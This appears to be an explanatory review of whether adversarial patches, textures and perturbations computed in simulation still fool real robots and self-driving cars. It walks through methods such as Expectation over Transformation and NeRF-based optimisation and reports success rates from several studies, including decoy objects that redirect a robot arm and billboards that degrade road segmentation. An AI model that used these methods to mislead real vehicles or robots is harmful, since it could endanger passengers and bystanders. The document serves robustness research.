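# Whether adversarial attacks found in simulation transfer to real robots and vehicles

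## What it means for a simulated attack to transfer

Many robots, drones and experimental cars steer using neural networks that turn camera images into movements. An adversarial attack on such a machine is an object, a picture or a change to the camera image, computed to make the network err. Researchers compute most of these attacks, and usually test them, in a simulator, a program that draws a scene and calculates how things in it move. Few studies have then tried an attack on a physical machine, and their results disagree.

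In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated attack on a real robot. Their network uses a camera on a robot's wrist to guide the arm to an object such as a soup can. In simulation, they computed a colour pattern for the surface of a second object, the decoy, so that the arm would head for it instead of the can. They then made a real cube and a real cylinder with printed patterns of this kind and placed them in front of a Fetch, a wheeled research robot with one arm. In the basic tests, where the decoy was still, fully visible and under ordinary light, the arm went for it in 50 to 73 per cent of trials, depending on the decoy and the target. This was less often than in simulation. The rate fell below half when they moved the decoy during the task or partly hid it.

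"The attack transferred" is a fair summary of that result, but it leaves open whether another lab could expect the same drop and how often the arm would have missed the can with no decoy on the table.

### Where the attack enters

The network under attack is the *policy*, the learned controller that turns observations, usually camera images, into actions such as steering or gripper motion. An *adversarial patch* is a flat pattern that an attacker optimises to make a model err. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with a printed sticker in *Adversarial Patch*. An image classifier labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but labelled it "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence when the sticker was on the table. They optimised the sticker over many backgrounds and positions, so an attacker could print it and place it almost anywhere. An *adversarial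 texture* is the same kind of pattern wrapped around a three-dimensional object, like the cube and the cylinder.

Attacks also differ in where they enter the chain from scene to network. A *digital perturbation* changes the pixels that the policy receives without placing anything in the scene. A *simulated attack* is an object in the simulator's scene, which the virtual camera captures from angles and distances that depend on the robot's movement. In a *physical attack*, someone prints, builds or displays the object in the real scene, and a real camera captures it.

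Papers use "physical" and "patch" loosely. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls its patch physical because the patch's image follows perspective and disappears behind other objects, but the success rates it reports across four sets of manipulation tasks come from a simulator. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a patch as a fixed region of the image whose pixels the attacker overwrites, which is a digital perturbation in the terms above.

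An attack's success can also depend on whether the robot is moving. An *open-loop* test checks what the policy would do on each of a fixed set of images. In a *closed-loop* test, each action changes what the policy sees next, so an early error can grow, or the policy can recover from it. Ye and colleagues attacked vision-language-action (VLA) models, large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. On recorded images from one scene, three perturbations computed from recordings brought the model's actions closer to the ones the attacker wanted than a perturbation from their own closed-loop method did. All three failed when the robot ran, because it moved into positions that the recordings did not contain. A good score on stored images is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on a moving robot, even in simulation.

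### Why researchers search in simulation

Researchers look for attacks in simulation largely because real-world testing is expensive and dangerous. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) describes testing full-size self-driving cars at their limits as expensive, hazardous and beyond most university departments, and instead uses a one-sixteenth-scale car and its simulated twin. A simulator also lets a researcher replay a failure from exactly the same starting position, and it allows far more attempts than would be practical by repainting a real object such as a mustard bottle. Lee and colleagues updated their texture 10,000 times in about five hours on a single graphics card, and each update used fresh views of the object in its latest colours.

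The other attraction of simulation is access to gradients. For each dot of colour in the pattern, the gradient gives the direction and strength of the change that would best push the policy's output towards the attacker's goal. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, rate gradient attacks as the greatest threat to neural networks when the attacker can see inside the model. To compute gradients for a pattern in a scene, the attacker has to trace the effect of a colour change through both the network and the process that turned the pattern into an image, and a real printer and camera provide no derivative for that process.

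Ordinary robot simulators don't provide a gradient either, because steps such as rasterisation (the conversion of shapes into pixels) block the calculation. Lee and colleagues got round this by rendering the scene in the simulator and only the attack object in a separate, differentiable renderer, then combining the two images. They ran their simulated evaluations with the simulator's standard renderer, so the texture had already transferred from one renderer to another before they tested it with a real camera.

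### Expectation over Transformation

A pattern tuned to a single picture tends to stop working once the camera moves or the light changes. The usual remedy is *Expectation over Transformation* (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The attacker optimises the pattern for its average effect over many viewing conditions. For a robot policy one can write it as

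$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\,L\big(\pi(t(x))\big)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the pattern, a list of colour values, and $t$ is one set of viewing conditions, which turns the pattern into the image the camera would deliver. The attacker draws these conditions from the distribution $\mathcal{T}$. The policy $\pi$ takes the image and returns an action, and the loss $L$ falls as the action gets closer to what the attacker wants. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the draws, and $x^{*}$ is the pattern with the lowest average loss. In practice the attacker draws a few conditions, renders the pattern under each, averages the gradients, shifts the colours a little and repeats with new draws.

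The distribution $\mathcal{T}$ represents everything the attacker assumes about the physical world. For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues included rotation in any direction, a range of camera distances, light from half to double strength, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. A classifier then labelled their printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and their printed baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. They note that the method is not guaranteed to work for views outside $\mathcal{T}$, and that a wider distribution generally requires a larger change to the object's surface.

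With a moving robot, unlike with the turtle, the texture affects where the arm goes and therefore which views occur. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by running the policy for a few steps against the current texture and taking the views from those runs.

### Three questions under one word

*Artefact transfer* means that a pattern designed in simulation also works, unchanged, on the physical machine. An attacker who has only a simulator needs this kind of transfer. Lee and colleagues tested it with decoy objects.

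*Vulnerability transfer* is the looser claim that a kind of attack that works on the simulated system also works on the physical one, even if the attacker has to optimise it again. In the small-car study, which concerns this kind of transfer, Stocco and colleagues trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on images from the real track, and computed a separate digital perturbation from each network's own training images. They did not test any perturbation from one setting in the other, so their results bear on whether real driving networks share a weakness with simulated ones, but cannot settle whether a perturbation from the simulator would have fooled the real car.

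*Predictive validity* is how well success rates or rankings from simulation forecast the physical ones. It matters more than the transfer of any single attack pattern to an engineer who wants to run fewer physical tests. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) studies predictive validity for ordinary disturbances such as blur, altered light and rearranged objects, with no attacker involved. It compares five policies in three simulators with the same policies on a real arm. Spearman correlation measures whether the simulator ranks the policies in the right order, and Pearson correlation measures how closely the relationship between simulated and real scores fits a straight line. Mean maximum rank violation weights each ranking mistake by the gap in the policies' real performance. For visual disturbances, the Spearman correlation ranged from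 0.0 in one simulator to 0.7 in another. The exact values deserve little weight because only five policies were ranked, but a simulator can evidently predict real performance poorly even without an attacker.

A simulator can also get the order of success rates right but their level wrong. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of simulated testing for surgical robots, reports both correlations and the mean bias error, which is the simulated success rate minus the real one, averaged over all pairs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, describes a video-generating model that tracked how a robot policy's success varied across kinds of unfamiliar condition, with a correlation of 0.86 for the strongest policy, but underestimated absolute success. Such a simulator might show which conditions are worst and still be no use for estimating how often the robot will fail.

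Artefact transfer can fail while vulnerability transfer holds. Suppose a team has a drone that lands on a painted pad. In their simulator, they design a poster that makes it veer away in 80 per cent of landings. They print the poster, but the real drone lands as reliably as before, so artefact transfer has failed. The team then photographs the actual yard and optimises a new poster on those photographs, and the real drone veers away in 15 landings out of 20. Vulnerability transfer therefore holds, though the team would have called the drone safe if they had tested only the first poster.

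Suppose a second team tests two landing policies, P and Q, each of which fails 5 per cent of the time when no poster is present. In simulation, the team's poster makes P fail in 80 per cent of landings and Q in 30 per cent. When the team prints the same poster and lays it out in the yard, P fails in 35 per cent and Q in 60 per cent. The poster transfers to both policies, but their ranking reverses, so a buyer who relied on the simulator would have picked the drone that fails more often with the real poster.

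### Net attack effect

Papers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attacked policy fails its task. The *targeted* rate counts only failures of the kind the attack aimed at, such as an arm reaching for the decoy and not merely missing the can. Both rates include failures that would have happened anyway, and real robots often fail without any help. The *net attack effect* takes those out:

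$$N = F_{\text{attack}} - F_{\text{clean}}$$

where $F_{\text{attack}}$ is the failure rate under attack and $F_{\text{clean}}$ is the failure rate without it, in the same environment. Simulation overstates an attack when $N$ is larger in the simulator than on the physical machine, and understates it when $N$ is smaller.

The subtraction can reverse a comparison. Take these invented figures for one policy and one patch:

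| | Fails under attack | Fails without attack | Net attack effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 70% | 5% | 65 points |
| Real robot | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

Simulation overstates the attack's net effect by 25 points. A reader comparing only the raw rates would conclude that simulation understates the danger, because the real robot looks more vulnerable by 10 points, but the real robot already performed worse without the attack.

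Subtracting the clean failure rate also has a weakness, because a robot that already fails 40 per cent of the time can get worse by at most 60 points. An alternative is to measure the share of otherwise successful runs that the attack spoils. If the attack never rescues a run that would have failed, that share is 65 out of 95 in the simulator and 40 out of 60 on the robot, or about 68 and 67 per cent, which are nearly equal. The clean failure rates therefore need to be reported with the net figure. The problem disappears when those rates are near zero in both the simulator and the real world, as in the small-car study, where each network first drove 50 laps of its own track without leaving the road.

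Comparing an attack with a clean baseline does not isolate the effect of the optimised pattern. In simulated tests by Liu and colleagues, a policy called FastWAM failed 4.5 per cent of its tasks with no patch present and 67.5 per cent with the more damaging of their two patches, a square 25 centimetres across. But a random patch raised the failure rate to 37.75 per cent, so more than half of the 63-point increase occurred without any optimisation. If a printed copy of such a patch also disrupted a real robot, a control with a random patch would be needed to tell whether the pattern's effect had transferred or the robot was just reacting to a large coloured square on the table.

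### Two gaps and three views

An attack's net effect could differ between simulation and the real world because of two gaps. The *rendering gap* is the difference between the image a simulator produces and the image a real camera would record. The *dynamics gap* is the difference between simulated and real motion, including differences in delay, friction, smoothing and the limits of the actuators (the motors that carry out the policy's commands).

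Stocco and colleagues concluded that simulation overstates physical vulnerability, because two of their three driving networks withstood adversarial perturbations better on the real track than in the simulator. The decoy experiment supports a second view, that simulated attacks largely carry over but lose some of their effect. A third view is that simulation understates the danger, because a real machine already has to cope with problems that the simulator leaves out, and the attack adds to them.

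## The case that simulation overstates physical vulnerability

In a simulator, the track looks the same on every lap, the lighting stays as the programmer set it, and the virtual camera may add no noise, so an attacker can fit a pattern very closely to the images. People who think simulation overstates physical vulnerability argue that this close fit is lost on a real machine, because its camera never captures quite the same image twice. In their view, failure counts from simulators are too high, and an engineer who relied on them would hold back machines that could have withstood real attacks.

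The best evidence for this view is the small-car study by Stocco and colleagues, who attacked a real car and a simulated copy with the same method and scored both on the same scale.

### The small car and its twin

Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, an open-source kit that comes with its own simulator. They drove it on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with one left bend and three right bends. They imported a photograph of the track into the simulator and matched the virtual camera's field of view, frame rate and height to those of the real camera. They also calibrated the real steering to the simulator's limit of 25 degrees either way and held the real and simulated cars to about 5 kilometres an hour.

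On laps without any attack, the steering angles in simulation and on the real track were statistically indistinguishable. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a later study of simulated testing, cites this result as evidence that the simulator models the car faithfully. But the real car's path was less smooth, and the networks' steering predictions were more uncertain on the real track. Stocco and colleagues warn that anyone who looked only at steering angles would wrongly conclude that behaviour transfers well.

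The study tested three lane-keeping networks, which only keep the car on the track. DAVE-2 is an NVIDIA design, and Epoch is a simple network that works from the current image. Chauffeur also uses information it extracted from the previous 100 images. To provide training data, a person drove 30 laps in simulation and 30 on the real track. Each design was trained twice, once on the simulated laps and once on the real ones.

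The attack was a *universal perturbation*, a single pattern of small pixel changes that software adds to every camera frame to push the steering left or right. For a small perturbation, its effect is roughly

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + g(x)\cdot\delta$$

where $f(x)$ is the steering angle for frame $x$, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $g(x)$ is the gradient of the steering angle with respect to the pixels. The attacker looks for the smallest $\delta$ that turns the steering the wrong way across the training images. If all the frames look alike, $g(x)$ hardly changes between them and one $\delta$ works for the whole lap. If the frames vary, the same $\delta$ may push hard on one frame and weakly on the next.

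Stocco and colleagues applied the perturbation in six ways: to the left for the whole lap, to the right for the whole lap, and near each of the four bends separately. They ran each of these once at normal strength and once at double strength, which makes 12 attacked laps for each network in each setting, or 36 pairs of laps in all.

A lap counted as a failure if the car left the track, even briefly. The severity score was 0 for a successful lap, 2 to 6 if the car left the track and recovered, and 11 to 15 if it did not recover, with higher scores for earlier failures. The simulator provided its car's exact position. For the real car, a separate neural network estimated the position from camera images, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres.

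### Thirty-two failures against twenty-two

The attacks made the simulated car fail on 32 of 36 laps and the real car on 22 of 36. None of the networks had left its track in 50 laps without an attack, so the attacks raised the failure rate by 89 percentage points in the simulator and 61 on the real car. Severity was equal in 20 of the 36 simulated and real pairs and worse in the simulator in the other 16.

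| Network | Failures, simulator | Failures, real car | Mean severity, simulator | Mean severity, real car | Pairs equal | Pairs worse in simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 12 | 0 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 4 | 8 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 13.8 | 9.0 | 4 | 8 |

The severity figures in the table are averages over all 12 laps. The published averages are slightly lower for Chauffeur in the simulator (5.1) and for Epoch on the real car (8.1), because they weight the two steering directions equally even though one had twice as many laps.

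Chauffeur accounts for eight of the ten extra failures in simulation, and Epoch for the other two. In six more of its pairs, Epoch left the track for good in both settings but got further around it on the real car.

DAVE-2 adds very little to the comparison. It left the track in the first sector on every attacked lap and got the maximum score of 15 in both settings. The real car could not have scored worse, so these laps would have looked the same whether the real DAVE-2 was far easier to attack than the simulated one or somewhat harder. Excluding DAVE-2 widens the gap, to 20 failures out of 24 in the simulator against 10 out of 24 on the real car. But the finding that no pair was worse on the real car is also weaker evidence, since 12 of the 36 pairs could not have been worse. Epoch had little room to do worse either, with an average score of 13.8 in simulation. Only Chauffeur had plenty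 of room, and it completed every lap on the real car.

The 36 pairs also reuse the same six trained networks, so they are not independent tests. A second lap under the same condition might have ended differently, particularly on the real track.

### Are clean images easier to attack?

Stocco and colleagues attribute the gap to the images, arguing that real images vary more and contain noise, while the simulator's pixel values are more predictable and therefore easier to attack. However, ordinary disturbances such as blur caused more failures on the real car than in the simulator, so the real car was not more robust in every respect.

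The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Random noise alone would make the steering jitter without reducing the attack's average effect, as long as $g(x)$ stayed the same. For the attack to weaken, the network's sensitivity has to vary from frame to frame or be lower overall. Training could lower it, because a network that has learned from varied, noisy images may rely less on any fine pattern of pixels. Its resistance would then come from its weights, so it might resist the attack just as well on clean images.

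The perturbations also differed. The method searches for the smallest change that reverses the steering, so the perturbation for a real-image network may have been weaker than the one for its simulated counterpart. One could test whether clean images explain the gap by adding realistic camera noise to the simulator's images and repeating the laps with the same network and perturbation. If failures fell towards the real car's level, clean images would be the likely cause.

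### Two lessons that pull apart

Stocco and colleagues conclude that attacks in simulation overestimate the number of failures, and that these failures do not correlate with those on the real car, which favours physical testing. But they also conclude that engineers can reliably test for adversarial attacks in simulation alone, with a good chance that the results will carry over to a physical car with the same model.

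Both could hold if the simulator served only as a cautious screen. Every lap that succeeded under attack in simulation also succeeded on the real track, so a pass in the simulator would be reassuring. But there were only four such laps, all of them Chauffeur's, which is a weak reason to skip physical tests. A failure in the simulator is harder to interpret. Of the 32 laps that failed there, 22 also failed on the real car. Without DAVE-2 the figure is 10 out of 20, so for Chauffeur and Epoch, a failure in simulation predicted the real result no better than chance.

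The simulator did better at ranking the networks. DAVE-2 was the most vulnerable by severity in both simulation and physical tests, followed by Epoch and then Chauffeur. Three networks are too few to establish that the simulator predicts physical rankings reliably, but this evidence suggests it would have been more useful for choosing between designs than for estimating how often one would fail.

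Even the 22 failures on the real car are little evidence of what an attacker could do with a printed pattern, because the perturbation was digital and didn't have to work after printing, at a distance or from a different angle. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) dismisses noise computed for one image as ineffective on the road and treats printable patches as the more serious concern. A universal perturbation is not tied to one image, but it still covers the whole frame, so the attacker needs control of the camera feed to apply it. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, point out that an attacker with that much access could do more damage by other means.

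On balance, this limitation supports the view that simulation overstates physical vulnerability, because the attack on the real car skipped the steps that usually weaken a physical attack and still caused fewer failures than in simulation. However, the experiment tested vulnerability transfer, not artefact transfer.

### From pasted patches to a printed poster

The other evidence for this view comes from a group in Pisa that printed its attacks. Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, attacked *semantic segmentation* networks, which label every pixel of an image as road, pavement, car and so on. They scored the labels by mean Intersection-over-Union (mIoU). For each class, the Intersection-over-Union is the area that the network labelled correctly divided by the area that belongs to the class in the network's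 labels, the true labels or both. The mIoU is the average over the classes, so 1 is perfect and a stronger attack gives a lower score.

The earlier of two studies by largely the same team tested patches on Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken from cars in real streets. The researchers optimised each patch on 250 of the photographs and then pasted it into 500 others. The largest random patch lowered the score of a network called ICNet from 0.78 to 0.60. Any patch hides part of the scene, and in the second study Rossolini and colleagues repeated the test without counting the pixels under the patch. The corresponding score was then 0.75, so most of the apparent damage from the random patch came from it covering things up. The optimised patch of the same size, about 9 per cent of the image, lowered ICNet's score to 0.43.

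Both papers then used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The team added roadside billboards at three places in a virtual town, retrained the networks on CARLA images, and computed new patches for each place. They optimised some patches with EOT, using random positions and sizes. For others, they took the exact positions of the camera and the billboard from the simulator and warped the patch as it would appear from each viewpoint. This *scene-specific* attack was usually at least as strong as the EOT attack. They attached each finished patch to its billboard, at 7.5 by 3.75 metres, and had the simulator render the scene.

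The table compares the two settings for the three networks tested in both. The photograph scores are for the largest single patch and exclude the pixels it covers. The last column gives the further loss from a scene-specific patch compared with a random patch on the same billboard.

| Network | Photographs, no patch | Random patch pasted in | EOT patch pasted in | Loss on a CARLA billboard, scenes 1 / 2 / 3 |
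|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.04 |
| BiSeNet | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
| DDRNet | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.13 / 0.06 |

Optimising the pattern lowered the networks' scores by 0.23 to 0.43 on the photographs, but by only 0.02 to 0.13 on the billboards. When Rossolini and colleagues used two billboards at once, each as large as the single one, the loss was still only 0.02 to 0.16.

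Finally, Nesti and colleagues printed a poster, one metre by two, and put it up outdoors. They had optimised it with EOT against ICNet, using 1,000 dashboard camera photographs of nearby streets. They report that the poster changed the predicted labels over a significant area, but that parts of the image far from the poster were unaffected. A random poster did not have this effect.

Rossolini and colleagues had no true labels for these streets, so they give no mIoU for the poster. Instead, they compared ICNet's labels for each video frame with its labels for the same frame after they had painted the poster white. In the earlier frames, when the poster was further away, the labels differed for fewer than 15 per cent of the pixels outside it. That share rose as the car approached.

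### Where the attack lost its strength

Nesti and colleagues conclude that these attacks are "notably less effective in the real world" and question their practical relevance to driving. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) repeats the point, describing the attack's performance as significantly degraded in real-world scenarios. But Nesti's team never measured a drop in effectiveness between the simulator and the street. They did not print the patches they had designed in CARLA, and both papers leave transfer from CARLA to the real world for future work.

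Comparing the poster with the billboards also doesn't show how much weaker the attack is outside simulation, because the two tests differed in other ways. The billboard patches had 14 times the poster's area. The team explains in its supplementary material (2022) that it kept the poster small to save money, and adds that such attacks could be an actual threat. The version of ICNet used in CARLA had extra training on simulated images. The team measured the billboards' effect by mIoU and the poster's by the share of changed pixels around it.

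The large, measured drop came earlier, between pasting a patch into a photograph (a digital perturbation) and placing it on a simulated billboard (a simulated attack). These experiments are therefore good evidence that digital tests can overstate an attack's effect, but much weaker evidence that simulators do, because most of the effect was gone before the team printed anything.

Some of that drop may occur just because a patch on a distant billboard takes up little of the image. The smallest pasted patch, at about 2 per cent of the image, lowered DDRNet's score by only 0.07, which is within the range of its losses on the billboards. But the smallest pasted patch still lowered ICNet's score by 0.14, several times its loss on any single billboard.

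The team also optimised patches without EOT, for one fixed position in the image and with no variation in size or light. These were the strongest patches when pasted into photographs. The largest lowered DDRNet's score to 0.09 in the first paper's figures, compared with 0.45 for an EOT patch and 0.65 for a random one. When the team made such patches for CARLA and put them on the billboards, DDRNet's score was at most 0.01 lower than with a random patch. Someone who tested only pasted patches would have picked the wrong attack as the most dangerous, and a simulator was enough to reveal the mistake.

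These results also count against the idea that clean images are generally easier to attack. According to Nesti and colleagues, CARLA's images lack camera noise and the small imperfections of real surfaces, yet the patches had little effect on them and did most of their damage on real photographs. The comparison is imperfect because the team added noise when retraining the networks for CARLA and the patches differed in apparent size. Still, clean images don't guarantee an easy attack, and how the pattern reaches the camera can matter more.

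*On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports a small experiment that took the step the Pisa group left out. The researchers trained a network on simulated images of simple shapes and optimised a patch to make it label a cylinder as a cube. When they printed the patch and photographed it in a real scene, the network again labelled the cylinder as a cube. This is artefact transfer, and it shows that a segmentation attack optimised in simulation can still work when printed. However, the experiment used only still images of simple objects, and the paper gives no physical success rate to compare with the simulated one.

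Much of the later work has stayed in simulation. *CARLA-GEAR*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues in the Pisa group, describes a tool that generates synthetic driving datasets for robustness tests. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) again pastes patches into images and then places them in CARLA, this time on the sides and backs of trucks. Such tests can show whether a patch still works when the viewpoint changes, but not how much CARLA's results differ from those on real streets.

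Published tests may also overstate the danger because the attacker usually knows the exact network. In the first CARLA scene, the patch made for BiSeNet lowered that network's score from 0.44 to 0.31. When Nesti and colleagues showed the same patch to ICNet and DDRNet, each scored 0.50, compared with 0.51 with a random patch. A real attacker who had to guess which network a car used might achieve almost nothing with such a billboard. This caveat concerns the attacker's knowledge, so it would apply just as much to a printed billboard whose designer had a copy of the network.

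### What a mislabelled pixel means for a car

These segmentation scores don't measure driving performance. The network labels the image, and other software uses those labels, often along with data from other sensors, to decide where to steer and when to brake. The Pisa group scored labels on collected images and video without any driving software acting on them, so their tests were open-loop in all three settings.

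The average score also doesn't show what kind of mistake the network made. Rossolini and colleagues tried to cause particular mistakes with patches pasted into photographs. Patches computed for one photograph at a time made DDRNet label almost the whole road as pavement, and its score for the road class fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Patches meant to work on every photograph lowered DDRNet's road score from 0.98 to 0.12, but ICNet's only fell from 0.98 to 0.94. Making the networks miss pedestrians was much harder. Patches meant for every photograph lowered the pedestrian score by 0.15 in BiSeNet and by 0.03 or less in the other two networks.

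A car might stop if it mistakes the road for pavement but keep going if it misses a pedestrian, so the second mistake could be far worse even if it affected far fewer pixels. Position also matters. In CARLA, ICNet failed to recognize parts of the pavement when the billboard was close to the camera. Nesti and colleagues call this a possible safety threat, but whether it is one depends on how the car uses the pavement's edge.

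Errors measured on stored images can overstate or understate the danger to a moving car. Stocco and colleagues cite earlier research in which two driving networks with similar prediction errors drove very differently, and other research in which small errors, each acceptable alone, added up to a safety violation once the car was moving. So neither the heavy damage on Cityscapes nor the mild effect of the poster shows whether a car would crash. The poster's effect was also greatest when the car was close, which leaves the car little time to correct a mistake but also gives the mistake little time to build up before the poster passes out of view.

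## The case that simulated attacks carry over

The Pisa group worked in CARLA and left tests on real streets for later. Other teams have since shown attack patterns to a small car, a robot arm and a drone while each was operating autonomously. People who think simulated attacks carry over take these experiments as evidence that a pattern designed in a sufficiently faithful simulator will usually work on the real machine, with a moderate loss of effectiveness. If they are right, an engineer should treat an attack found in simulation as a real weakness until a physical test rules it out.

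The argument starts with policies that work both in simulation and in the real world. If a network drives well in a simulator and on a real track, it must respond to the two sets of images in much the same way, so a pattern that misleads it in one place should mislead it in the other. But good driving on clean images shows only that the steering angles are similar in both. It doesn't guarantee the two things an attack needs to carry over: that the real camera records roughly the same change in the pixels, and that the network is about as sensitive to that change as it was in the simulator.

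### A car in a copy of its own room

In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) attacked a small robot car with a pattern computed in a digital copy of the room where it drove. They made the copy by *neural rendering*, in which a neural network learns a scene from photographs and can then generate views of it from new positions. They used a neural radiance field (NeRF), which stores colour and density throughout the space and calculates each pixel by adding these up along the line of sight. Every step has a derivative, so a NeRF, unlike CARLA, provides gradients.

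They set the attack up as an optimal-control problem, which means that they chose the object's colours to make the whole drive go as badly as possible. In simplified notation:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{t} d(s_t)\qquad\text{where}\qquad s_{t+1}=F\big(s_t,\ \pi(R_\theta(s_t))\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the car's position and heading at step $t$, and $d$ is its distance from the centre of the track. The renderer $R_\theta$ draws the camera's view from that position, with the colours $\theta$ on the attack object. The policy $\pi$ turns the view into a steering command, and $F$ moves the car. Each view depends on the earlier steering, so the search favours patterns whose effect builds up over many frames.

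Each attack took 50 updates, and each update began with a simulated drive. The program then worked backwards through the drive, calculated how much a change at each moment would have added to the total deviation, and adjusted the colours accordingly. When calculating the gradient, Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues ignored the fact that a car already pushed off course sees the pattern from a different angle, because including this effect made the objective too jagged to help them find practical attacks.

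The real vehicle was a RACECAR/J, a small research car whose camera supplied ten images a second. It drove around a square track marked with green tape on the floor of a room. The driving network ran on a separate computer, which sent steering commands wirelessly. The network was a variant of the NVIDIA design behind DAVE-2, which left the track on every attacked lap of the small-car study. The team trained it to imitate a conventional controller that got the car's position from a motion-capture system. They built the copy of the room from 2,161 phone images, some taken by a person walking around and others with the phone attached to the car.

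The pattern covered one face of a cube at a corner of the track, where the car would see it as it turned. The team tested the pattern on the real car in two ways. In what they call the green-screen test, software drew the pattern onto the camera images in the right perspective while the car drove, so the perturbation was digital, although the car and its motion were real. They then carried out a physical attack by displaying the pattern on a 27-inch monitor at the corner.

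They also rehearsed the experiment with CARLA standing in for the real world. They learned a copy of a CARLA junction from 1,800 images, optimised the textures of two small cars and three fire hydrants inside the copy, and moved the results back into CARLA. In each setting they computed five attacks from different random starting points and used random textures as a control. The table gives the average total deviation, the distance from the centre of the road or track summed over the drive. The CARLA and real-car figures are on different scales. "Target scene" means where the attack finally had to work, either CARLA or the real room.

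| Test | No attack, target scene | Random, learned copy | Optimised, learned copy | Random, target scene | Optimised, target scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, straight on | 1,166 | 1,132 | 2,347 | 1,193 | 1,702 |
| CARLA, right turn | 1,315 | 2,084 | 4,105 | 1,476 | 2,101 |
| CARLA, left turn | 1,448 | 1,460 | 4,125 | 1,158 | 2,240 |
| Real car, overlay on camera feed | 48 | 34 | 157 | 46 | 248 |
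| Real car, monitor | 48 | 34 | 157 | 47 | 76 |

The gap between the optimised and random textures in each scene is a fair measure of what carried over, because a random texture also puts an odd-looking object in view. In CARLA, the gap was between 31 and 42 per cent of its size in the learned copy. With the overlay on the real car, it grew from 123 to 202. With the monitor, it shrank to 29, less than a quarter of what the learned copy had predicted.

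Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues describe the monitor attack as "relatively diminished", but even that overstates its measured effect. The five attacks averaged 76 with a standard deviation of 48, which is not clearly above the 47 for random textures. Four ordinary drives scoring 52 and one excursion scoring 172 would produce about the same figures. That would fit the team's report that the car understeered and left the track "on occasion", whereas it never left with a random texture. The monitor test is therefore good evidence that a pattern from a learned copy can push a real car off its track, but it gives little indication of how often that would happen.

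The overlay result helps show where the attack lost strength. When software inserted the pattern almost unchanged into the camera images, the real car went further off course than the simulated one. So the network was still sensitive to the pattern when real images surrounded it, and the car's real motion didn't reduce the error. The attack lost most of its strength when a monitor displayed the pattern and a camera captured it. The team suspects that the monitor altered the pattern's appearance. They had chosen a monitor to simplify the lighting, so a printed sign would face difficulties that this test avoided.

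Even with the overlay, attacks in the real room were sometimes very sensitive to the car's position, so the team optimised them over several starting positions scattered around the planned one. An attacker who couldn't predict roughly where the car would approach from might have done worse.

### How close the copy has to be

Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues limit their claim of transfer to cases where the learned scene is sufficiently close to the real one. They don't say how close is enough, which makes the claim hard to test, because anyone can blame a failed transfer on a poor copy. The CARLA rehearsal suggests that the requirement is strict. The team saw only a minor visual difference between the copy and the original, and the pattern was never printed or captured by a real camera, but the attack still lost more than half of its effect. The team attributes this loss to visual imperfections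 in the copy.

Two images can look alike to a person and still affect a network differently. A better check than visual similarity would be to compare the policy's steering on matched pairs of real and rendered views. Before building anything, an engineer could also compare the gradients over the part of the image where the pattern will appear. If the gradients point in different directions, the attack will probably be weaker outside simulation.

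The team also narrowed the gap by training the driving network partly on images from the learned copy, using 9,584 real images and 12,000 rendered ones for the real car. They had done something similar in CARLA, so that the policy would not fail in the copy merely because the copy looked slightly different. This makes sense in an experiment about textures. But a real attacker would usually face a policy that had not been trained on images from the attacker's copy of the scene, and its behaviour in that copy might be a worse guide to its behaviour on the road.

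A further test in CARLA hints that some kinds of attack transfer better than others. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues first retrained the policy on the attacked scenes, after which the original attacks caused little more deviation than an ordinary drive. They then attacked a retrained policy by moving the objects as well as recolouring them. On the right turn, the attack was as strong in CARLA as in the learned copy, with deviations of 2,707 and 2,682, against 1,648 with no attack. On the left turn, deviation rose from 1,523 to 1,808, though random search did almost as well. On the straight route, the attack failed in CARLA. A fire hydrant's position plausibly survives a change of renderer better than its exact colours do, but one junction is weak evidence, and the team did not try this attack on the real car.

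They expected better neural rendering to improve their method, and work on the technique has continued. In *Neural Rendering for Autonomous Driving*, Lindström (2026) treats high-fidelity simulation as essential for developing and validating self-driving cars, because testing enough cases on real roads is unsafe and impractical. More faithful rendering would probably have reduced the loss in CARLA. It would have helped less in the monitor test, where the overlay had already worked at full strength and the remaining problem was getting the pattern from the screen into the camera.

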